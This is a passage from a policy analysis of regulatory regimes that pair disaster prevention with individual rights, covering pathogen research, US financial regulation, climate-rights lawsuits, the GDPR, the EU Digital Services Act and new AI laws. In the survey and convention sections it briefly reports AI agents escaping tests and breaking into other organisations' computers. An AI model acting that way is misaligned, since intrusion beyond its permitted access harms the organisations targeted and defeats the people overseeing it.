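A new US policy on pathogen research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They missed that deadline, and Reason (2025) quoted a former NIH adviser who saw no practical reason for the delay. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

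The policy bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. The term covers experiments that could have serious consequences for society and that do one of seven things, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening a vaccine's effect on it or recreating an extinct one. The ban includes creating "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. An independent body must review any project that might fall under the ban, within 90 days if possible. Institutions that violate the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

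The policy would still not bind the hypothetical company, because it only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar procedures. The US government acknowledges that stopping such work everywhere would require new legislation. Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves foreign institutions or people on a list of concern. A team could therefore use AI to design a new pathogen without breaching the ban, as long as nobody planned to make it.

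Much of the policy does not seem to be in operation yet. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, and research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up review committees. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed potentially dangerous projects as paused until NIH sets its own requirements, and NIH does not appear to have set them since.

The pause affects 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, says in the same article that the policy might prove too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds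 shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

NIH is also revising its general biosafety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from genetic engineering to all research with biohazards, including unmodified pathogens that cause human disease. The rules would cover privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money. Institutions would have to report every incident, including possible exposures, in the two highest-security types of laboratory (NIH comparison table, 2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and the rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

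American research rules have only partial coverage. They have clearly led researchers to ask routinely for consent, but it is less certain that review boards prevent harm. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, found that federal agencies had not worked out how to measure the boards' effectiveness.

Neither system has taken money from the other. But the freeze on tuberculosis projects, meant to prevent a disaster that those projects were unlikely to cause, may deprive future patients of a treatment.

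### Borrowers and the banking system

In the years before 2008, American lenders sold millions of subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. Many had a low interest rate for two years and a higher one afterwards. A family that borrowed $200,000 over 30 years at 7% would pay about $1,330 a month, rising to about $1,740 if the rate went up to 10% after two years. Some lenders never checked whether borrowers could afford the higher payments, because they quickly sold the loans to investors.

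Borrowers suffered first, when they lost their homes. But banks around the world had bought securities that depended on those mortgages, and losses from rising defaults helped bring down several large financial firms. A regulator who had stopped lenders from making unaffordable loans would have protected families and made the financial system safer.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised the safety of many banks, and from 1994 it could also ban unfair practices by mortgage lenders of all kinds. It did not use that power broadly until July 2008. It had both jobs but neglected consumer protection, which ended up harming financial stability too.

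In 2010 Congress assigned consumer protection and financial stability to separate bodies. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over powers that seven agencies had shared, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). It also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to watch for systemic risk, the risk that the whole financial system fails. The bureau's director has one of the council's ten votes, so the director can tell the officials responsible for stability about widespread abuse.

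Since 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers can repay. DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon estimated in *Regulating Household Leverage* (2020) that this rule eliminated 15% of the high-debt loans it affected and reduced the debt of 20% of the remaining borrowers. But they also estimated that it would have reduced defaults only slightly during the housing crisis. By early 2025 the bureau had obtained about $20 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief for consumers.

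The council has had a weaker record. It can place large nonbank firms under Federal Reserve supervision, and did so with four, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. In 2016 a judge overturned its decision on MetLife, partly because the council had not considered the cost to the company. By late 2018 the council had released the other three, and it does not appear to have chosen another firm since.

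Banks hold much more capital than they did in 2008, mainly because of other reforms. Even so, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. Congress had loosened the rules in 2018 for banks of its size.

### What has become of the consumer bureau

The consumer bureau has shrunk sharply since Russell Vought became its acting director in February 2025. That year Congress lowered the maximum the bureau can request from the Federal Reserve from $823 million to $446 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Vought argued that the bureau could not request any money because the Federal Reserve had no "combined earnings". After a judge rejected this argument, Vought asked for $145 million, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Mixed Messages on CFPB Set for Grilling by Full DC Court*.

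Consumers have already lost some protection. The bureau has dropped at least half of its enforcement actions, according to Banking Dive's account of the GAO audit. Vought first proposed cutting the staff from about 1,700 to 200 (Congressional Research Service, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget*), and a later plan would cut it from 1,174 to 556 (ABA Banking Journal, *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce*, 2026). In *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (2026), Gradler told Vought that the smaller bureau could still meet its legal obligations. The staff union's president called that idea laughable, Banking Dive reported.

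The courts have so far prevented the mass layoffs. An appeals court refused to let them go ahead immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). In July a district judge put the new plan on hold so that Brian Johnson, the nominee for director, could review it. According to Banking Dive, the hold lasts until 60 days after the Senate confirms Johnson, or until 3 January 2027 if the Senate has not confirmed him by then.

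Finance technically passes the balance test, because the stability council did not take the bureau's money or staff. Congress and the administration cut the bureau for their own reasons. The effect on borrowers is much the same as if the council had taken them, and the council may also learn less about abusive lending if fewer people are looking for it.

### Climate cases based on individual rights

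Courts, rather than any agency, have combined human rights with climate policy by considering whether governments that do too little about climate change violate people's rights.

The Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, won the first major case. In 2015 a court ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The country was then on course for a cut of at most 17%. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Earlier climate treaties had set targets but gave citizens no way to enforce them.

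The Netherlands narrowly met the target. Official statisticians first estimated the 2020 emissions cut at 24.5% and later revised it to 25.5%. The government had closed a coal power station in Amsterdam early, partly because of the case. But the pandemic also reduced traffic and industrial activity in 2020, and emissions rose by about 2% the next year. In January 2022 the government limited how much power the remaining coal plants could produce, then lifted the limit in June when Russia reduced gas supplies.

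The effect on the climate was small. Raising the Dutch cut from 17% to 25% means about 18 million fewer tonnes of emissions a year, out of more than 50 billion worldwide:

18 million ÷ 50 billion = about 0.04%

A national court can make its government cut emissions further, but even full compliance cannot protect citizens from other countries' emissions. Other courts have followed the Dutch example, so their combined effect is larger. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to future generations. Within two months parliament raised the 2030 target for emissions cuts from 55% to 65%.

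In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights upheld an association's complaint about Switzerland's climate policy. Both houses of the Swiss parliament declared in June 2024 that the country was already doing enough. The government largely agreed and pointed to laws passed since the period the judges examined. In March 2025 the committee of European governments that supervises compliance with the court's judgments asked Switzerland for more evidence, including on how it had calculated its limit on total emissions. Swiss voters had approved a net-zero law in 2023, before the judgment, so a later fall in emissions would not by itself show that the judgment worked.

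The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave its opinion on states' climate duties on 23 July 2025, after a campaign by the Pacific state of Vanuatu. The judges unanimously found that general international law, as well as treaties, requires all states to protect the climate. They also found that a clean, healthy and sustainable environment is necessary for other human rights. A state that breaks these duties may have to compensate those it harms.

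The opinion is not binding and has shown little sign so far of changing what large emitters do. The Global Carbon Project, a group of climate scientists, projected that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels would rise by 1.1% in 2025 to a record 38.1 billion tonnes. Less than seven months after the opinion, the United States repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The opinion may matter more in later lawsuits, where national judges can rely on it.

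### One agency or two, shared data and the right to sue

| | Industrial accidents | Medical research | Finance | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | One directive for both aims | Separate rules and committees | Two bodies, with the bureau's director on the council | Separate treaties that courts read together |
| Shared information | Accident database and safety details for residents | Little, except where a trial needs both approvals | Complaints and market data, through the council | National emissions figures |
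| Who can sue | Residents, over information and planning | Participants in some cases, but rarely a laboratory's neighbors before an accident | Borrowers, under some lending laws | Some associations, and individuals in some national courts |
| Coverage | Good | Partial | Good for mortgages | Good in principle |
| Conduct | Probably safer | More consent, with unclear effects on safety | Fewer risky mortgages | Some change in the Netherlands and Germany |
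| Balance | Too little data on residents' rights | Separate budgets, but a freeze on some useful research | Consumer bureau much weaker | No sign of a conflict |

Whether one agency handles both kinds of regulation or two agencies split them seems to matter less than one might expect. Before 2008, the Federal Reserve was responsible for both supervising banks and protecting consumers, and it neglected consumers. Congress then moved consumer protection to a separate bureau, which opponents could weaken without touching bank supervision.

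Whether anyone else can act when the responsible agency does nothing may matter more. Dutch citizens could use the courts to force their government to act. Borrowers can still sue lenders who ignore the repayment rule, and state attorneys general can enforce much of the federal consumer law even if the bureau does not. People who live near a high-security laboratory have no comparable power. The pathogen rules depend mostly on the agencies that fund the research. The White House ordered officials to revise or replace the previous version one day before it was due to take effect.

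Lawsuits helped least where the harm came from abroad, as with climate change, or where a judgment came after the danger had passed, as in Manfredonia.

Shared data helped where officials collected it in a standard form. Both sides in the Urgenda case could use the same emissions figures, so they argued mainly about what the law required. The Seveso database has gaps, but it includes near misses that countries consider instructive, so engineers can learn from those at other plants. Research ethics boards and biosafety committees have no common record of that kind.

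### How much four cases can support

These four regimes are old, well documented and well known, and most of them began after a disaster or scandal that made reform popular, so they are not a random sample. Less famous combined regimes may have failed without attracting much study. The four also differ in many ways, including the country, the industry and the age of the rules, so nobody can isolate the effect of having one agency or letting citizens sue.

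Rare disasters create a further problem. Suppose a country has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a chemical accident that kills thousands of people, and a new law halves that risk. The chance of seeing no such accident in 40 years is:

without the law: 0.999^40 = 96%
with the law: 0.9995^40 = 98%

Forty years without a major accident would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the law worked. Inspectors' findings and near misses are better evidence because they are more common.

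The Seveso Directive has combined accident prevention with rights for residents since 1982, so one law can pursue both aims for decades. The Federal Reserve's record before 2008 shows that an agency given both jobs may not do both. But the four cases cannot show that a combined regime prevents more catastrophes than two separate ones would.

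## Have combined regimes worked in digital and AI law?

Digital laws have a shorter record than the rules on chemical plants or medical research, but they regulate problems closer to AI, because the software affects millions of people and its makers know far more about it than regulators do. The same tests of coverage, conduct and balance apply, although neither the GDPR nor the EU's law on online platforms focuses on disasters that kill many people at once. Both combine individual rights with a duty on organizations to look for risks in advance, which catastrophe-based laws also impose.

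### The GDPR's rights and its risk-based duties

Most rights under the GDPR don't depend on risk. A bakery has to tell a customer what data it holds about her, just as a bank does. Other duties increase with the risk to people. Under Article 35, an organization must complete a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Examples include profiling people to make important decisions about them and using health records on a large scale. The organization must explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and choose measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before starting.

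The duty to report data breaches similarly increases with risk. An organization does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Otherwise it must tell the authority within 72 hours, and also warn the people affected if the risk to them is high.

The maximum fine for violating people's rights is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, and the maximum for skipping an impact assessment is half that.

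The GDPR changed some conduct quickly. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that more than 27,000 websites used 15% fewer outside technology companies, such as advertising trackers, for EU visitors in the week after the law took effect. Most of the drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, although the drop lasted in advertising. Nouwens and colleagues found in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) that only 11.8% of the British websites they checked, all of which used one of the five most popular tools for requesting consent, met minimal legal requirements.

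A few companies have received large fines, but most are unlikely to be fined at all. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €5.9 billion in fines by January 2025, a fifth of it from a single fine on Meta. The campaign group noyb calculated from official statistics that 1.3% of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The low rate is not surprising, since many complaints are minor, but it means an ordinary company has little reason to fear a fine.

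The two halves of a combined regime also compete for staff. For *GDPR in Practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 people at data protection authorities in all 27 member states. Many said that individual complaints took up so much time that they could seldom start investigations of their own. Complaints were limiting preventive work, whereas critics of catastrophe-based rules worry that prevention will crowd out individual rights.

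Researchers know much less about the impact assessments, because organizations don't have to publish them. In one British case, the regulator, which applies a near copy of the GDPR, provisionally found in October 2023 that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, a chatbot already available to Snapchat users. Snap rewrote its assessment, and the regulator accepted the new version in May 2024. The chatbot stayed available throughout, even though the assessment was meant to be done before launch.

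### The Digital Services Act's yearly cycle

The Digital Services Act (DSA), in full effect since February 2024, requires the largest platforms and search engines to publish their risk assessments. This applies to services with at least 45 million users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Their users also have individual rights, including the right to an explanation when a platform removes a post and the right to contest the removal.

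"Systemic risk" has a third meaning in this law, besides those in finance and the AI Act. It covers harm to society that a platform's design or use may cause. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) sets out the four categories: illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights; threats to elections, public debate and public security; and gender-based violence or harm to public health and well-being. The cycle has five steps:

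1. The platform assesses these risks every year, including the part played by its recommendation, advertising and moderation systems.
2. It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.
3. An independent auditor, whom the platform pays, checks whether it has met its duties.
4. If the auditor finds faults, the platform has a month to say how it will correct them or why it won't.
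5. It publishes the assessment, the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit.

The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

The DSA's broad coverage is a strength. A recommendation system that slightly harms millions of teenagers can pose a systemic risk under the act even if no single teenager could prove a case. A chatbot built into a platform can also pose one.

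### What researchers found in the risk reports

The first reports came out in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls them an important step, because major platforms had never had to report on how their services might threaten fundamental rights.

Later rounds improved mainly in presentation. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by ECNL, a civil society organization in The Hague, reviews three rounds of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Four of the five platforms now include a section on fundamental rights, which most left out at first. But none of the reports covered every right in the EU Charter, and none seriously assessed the platform's own effect on privacy, although all five platforms depend on collecting personal data. TikTok rated its remaining risk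 to fundamental rights as "medium" without explaining which rights were most affected or how it had judged severity and probability.

Some of the evidence in the reports proves little. X sometimes labels a post and restricts how many people see it. Users appealed about 2% of these labels, and X reversed 1% of the decisions they appealed, which it interpreted as roughly 99% accuracy. For every 10,000 labeled posts, that means:

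appeals = 10,000 × 2% = 200
reversals = 200 × 1% = 2

Nobody had reviewed the other 9,800 labels on appeal, and users may not have known about the labels or thought an appeal worth the trouble. When rights violations are diffuse, people often mistake a lack of complaints for a lack of errors.

Appeals on other platforms suggest errors can be common. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation and reversed 247,357 decisions, or 51%. TikTok restored about 43% of the items that users complained about, and reported that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. Both TikTok figures could be true, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. But ECNL found that neither company seriously discussed the reversals, or what they meant for free expression, in its risk report.

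Reports on elections also improved little. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, examined seven services. EPD's *The Digital Services Act* summarizes the result as "no meaningful evolution" between the first two published sets of reports in how companies describe and address threats to elections and public debate.

### What the audits add

Auditors have been willing to find fault. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that in the second audit cycle, 19 platforms received negative overall opinions, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Stripchat received a fully positive one. KPMG (2026), which itself audits platforms, reports that the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% between the first two years. The two counts are compatible because one failed duty makes the overall opinion negative.

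Auditors check platforms' effects on society less thoroughly. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes audits of systemic risk duties as shallow, with limited testing and a surprising reluctance to judge recommendation systems. Some auditors also left out duties that the Commission was already investigating, often the most important ones. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined audits of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems even in how auditors verified the companies' transparency data.

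Auditors paid by the companies they audit have an incentive to be lenient. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it negative opinions on assessing and reducing systemic risk. X then changed auditors, while other platforms mostly kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons for the change, but it could still discourage auditors who want to keep their clients from giving negative opinions.

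### Which decisions concerned systemic risk

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, charging X €120 million for misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). That fine had nothing to do with systemic risk, but the Commission has since turned to the risk assessments themselves.

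| Company | Subject | Stage | Systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | Badges, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine | No, transparency and deceptive design |
| X, January 2026 | Grok, the chatbot on its platform | Investigation | Yes |
| Temu, May 2026 | Illegal products | €200 million fine | Yes, assessment |
| AliExpress, July 2026 | Illegal products | €550 million fine | Yes, assessment and mitigation |
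| TikTok, February and November 2026 | Addictive design and "rabbit holes" of harmful videos | Preliminary findings | Yes |
| Temu, November 2026 | Illegal products | Preliminary finding | Yes, mitigation |
| Meta, November 2026 | Tools for reporting content and making complaints | Commission accepted Meta's commitments | No, users' rights |
| Meta, December 2026 | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding | Yes |

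A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can still answer. AliExpress has said it will appeal its fine, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), so the courts may narrow what the Commission can demand.

Both fines for systemic risk concerned unsafe or illegal goods, not a platform's effects on fundamental rights. The cases against TikTok come closer to addressing such effects. The Commission faults TikTok for not assessing how repeated recommendations may lead users into sequences of videos about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). Individual rights have advanced separately, through commitments in which Meta has promised Facebook and Instagram users complaint systems that are easier to find (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026).

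The results on conduct are mixed. In October 2026, the EU backed Temu's plan for correcting its assessment (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026). A month later, the European Commission preliminarily found that Temu's measures against illegal products were also inadequate (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The evidence may date from before the plan, so it doesn't show that the plan failed, but it does show that writing a better assessment is separate from selling safer toys.

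Meta's record is more discouraging. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk from scam advertisements, but the risk stayed largely unchanged over its first four annual reports.

### Do self-assessments turn rights into paperwork?

The legal scholar Ari Waldman argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that companies replace the substance of privacy law with symbols of compliance, such as policies, training sessions and assessment forms. Regulators and judges may then mistake these symbols for protection. On this view, a risk assessment can leave people worse off than no assessment, because it gives the company an official-looking defense of a harmful product.

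X's treatment of Grok supports the objection. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three annual reports assessed the chatbot, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Users then created at least 23,000 such images with Grok. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If she is right, the DSA already covered Grok, but X left its most dangerous feature out of its own assessment, and the yearly cycle did not correct the omission in time.

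The Commission replies that it now checks the content of risk assessments. When it fined Temu, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that these assessments "are not box-ticking exercises". *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports that, to test Temu's claims, an independent organization bought products on the site. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) sees the same approach in a case about young children on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission called Meta's assessment in that case "incomplete and arbitrary" because it had not adequately considered outside evidence.

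Older evidence also suggests that paperwork can change companies. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in five countries. They found that privacy influenced business decisions most in Germany and the United States, where the officers had real authority and others, such as regulators, employees or the press, kept pressing the company. France and Spain had more detailed formal requirements, but companies there were more inclined to treat privacy as filing the right documents.

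So the reply works where an outsider can test a company's claims and punish false ones, which is easier with a charger than with a right. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Click, Branch, Audit* that the DSA doesn't specify how to assess effects on rights, which rights to put first or what evidence is enough. They propose a decision tree in which the assessor takes each part of a platform, names the people and the right affected, applies a proportionality test to decide whether the interference is justified, and then rates how severe, lasting and reversible its effects are. Because the tree records every answer, an auditor could see where a company had decided that a harm was acceptable. The team developed it in workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts using invented users, so nobody yet knows whether it would change a real platform's conclusions.

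### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines both kinds of protection. It regulates "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, lending and hiring. Companies that supply it must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, provide for human oversight and keep records. They must also try to assess its effect on fundamental rights, but the act doesn't strictly require them to complete the assessment.

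The other half requires developers of very large models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the science ministry. The government's decree added conditions for coverage, including that the model use the most advanced technology. According to The Guardian, officials conceded in January 2026 that no model in the world met the threshold.

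The act would cover the recruitment firm's ranking software, but it is less clear whether it would help the applicant with the career break. The act states as a general principle that people affected by AI should get a meaningful explanation, but Korean civil society groups complained that the specific protections were for "users", meaning the hospitals, banks and other organizations that use AI. The supermarket would probably count as a user, and the applicant would not.

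Fines reach only 30 million won, about $20,000. A company that neglects its high-impact duties can be fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act does fairly well on coverage on paper, but its effects on conduct and balance cannot be judged yet. The same is true of the EU AI Act as a combined regime, because its duties for high-risk uses have not started.

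### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires governments to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life. Governments must provide remedies for people whose rights a system violates and have risks assessed before and during use. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

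The treaty is looser for private companies, because each government may apply the obligations to them directly or choose other measures. Governments also need not apply the obligations to national security activities. But the treaty's exclusion for research is narrower than the EU AI Act's, because the treaty covers systems still in development if testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could use this provision to supervise tests in which an agent might break into other organizations' computers, without having to establish whether the company had placed the model on the market.

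The Council of Europe has also published a voluntary assessment method called HUDERIA. Assessors first examine where the AI system will operate, what could go wrong there, and whether AI is suitable for the task at all. They then consult the people likely to be affected, and rate each possible harm by its scale, the number of people it would reach, how reversible it is and how likely it is. Finally, they plan how to prevent or reduce the harms and provide remedies, and they repeat the process when the system or its surroundings change. In the hiring example, consultation might reveal the penalty for career breaks before the software rejected anyone, provided the assessors included parents.

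The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. No signatory had ratified it by the end of 2025, although the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan had signed it. Even if enough signatories ratified it soon afterwards, there would be almost no record of governments applying it.

### What 76 experts expected to work

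We have little experience with AI laws, so expert opinion is one of the few other guides. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. The experts rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk. The three measures that did best were rated highly and were often among the experts' ten preferred measures.

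| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work (lowest to highest of the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Limits set by a third party that would halt development | 51–78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

The top three therefore did well across all four risks, from weapons to bias. That is encouraging for combined regimes, because a government could use one system of reports, assessments and audits for both kinds of harm. The results for limits and filters depended more on the risk.

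The pooled percentages don't show whether experts in AI safety and discrimination agreed on the top three. Of the 76 people surveyed, about 29 worked on AI safety and 14 on discrimination. If everyone answered every question, 60% agreement required 46 people, and that many could have agreed even if every discrimination expert had disagreed.

The survey has other weaknesses. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited took part, and just 8% of participants worked in industry. The survey also dates from 2024, before AI agents had escaped tests and broken into other companies' systems.

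Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law would require companies to adopt each measure, that companies would carry it out properly and that a capable regulator would supervise them. Real laws don't always meet these conditions. The DSA makes risk assessments and audits compulsory, but X was still able to leave Grok out of three reports in a row.
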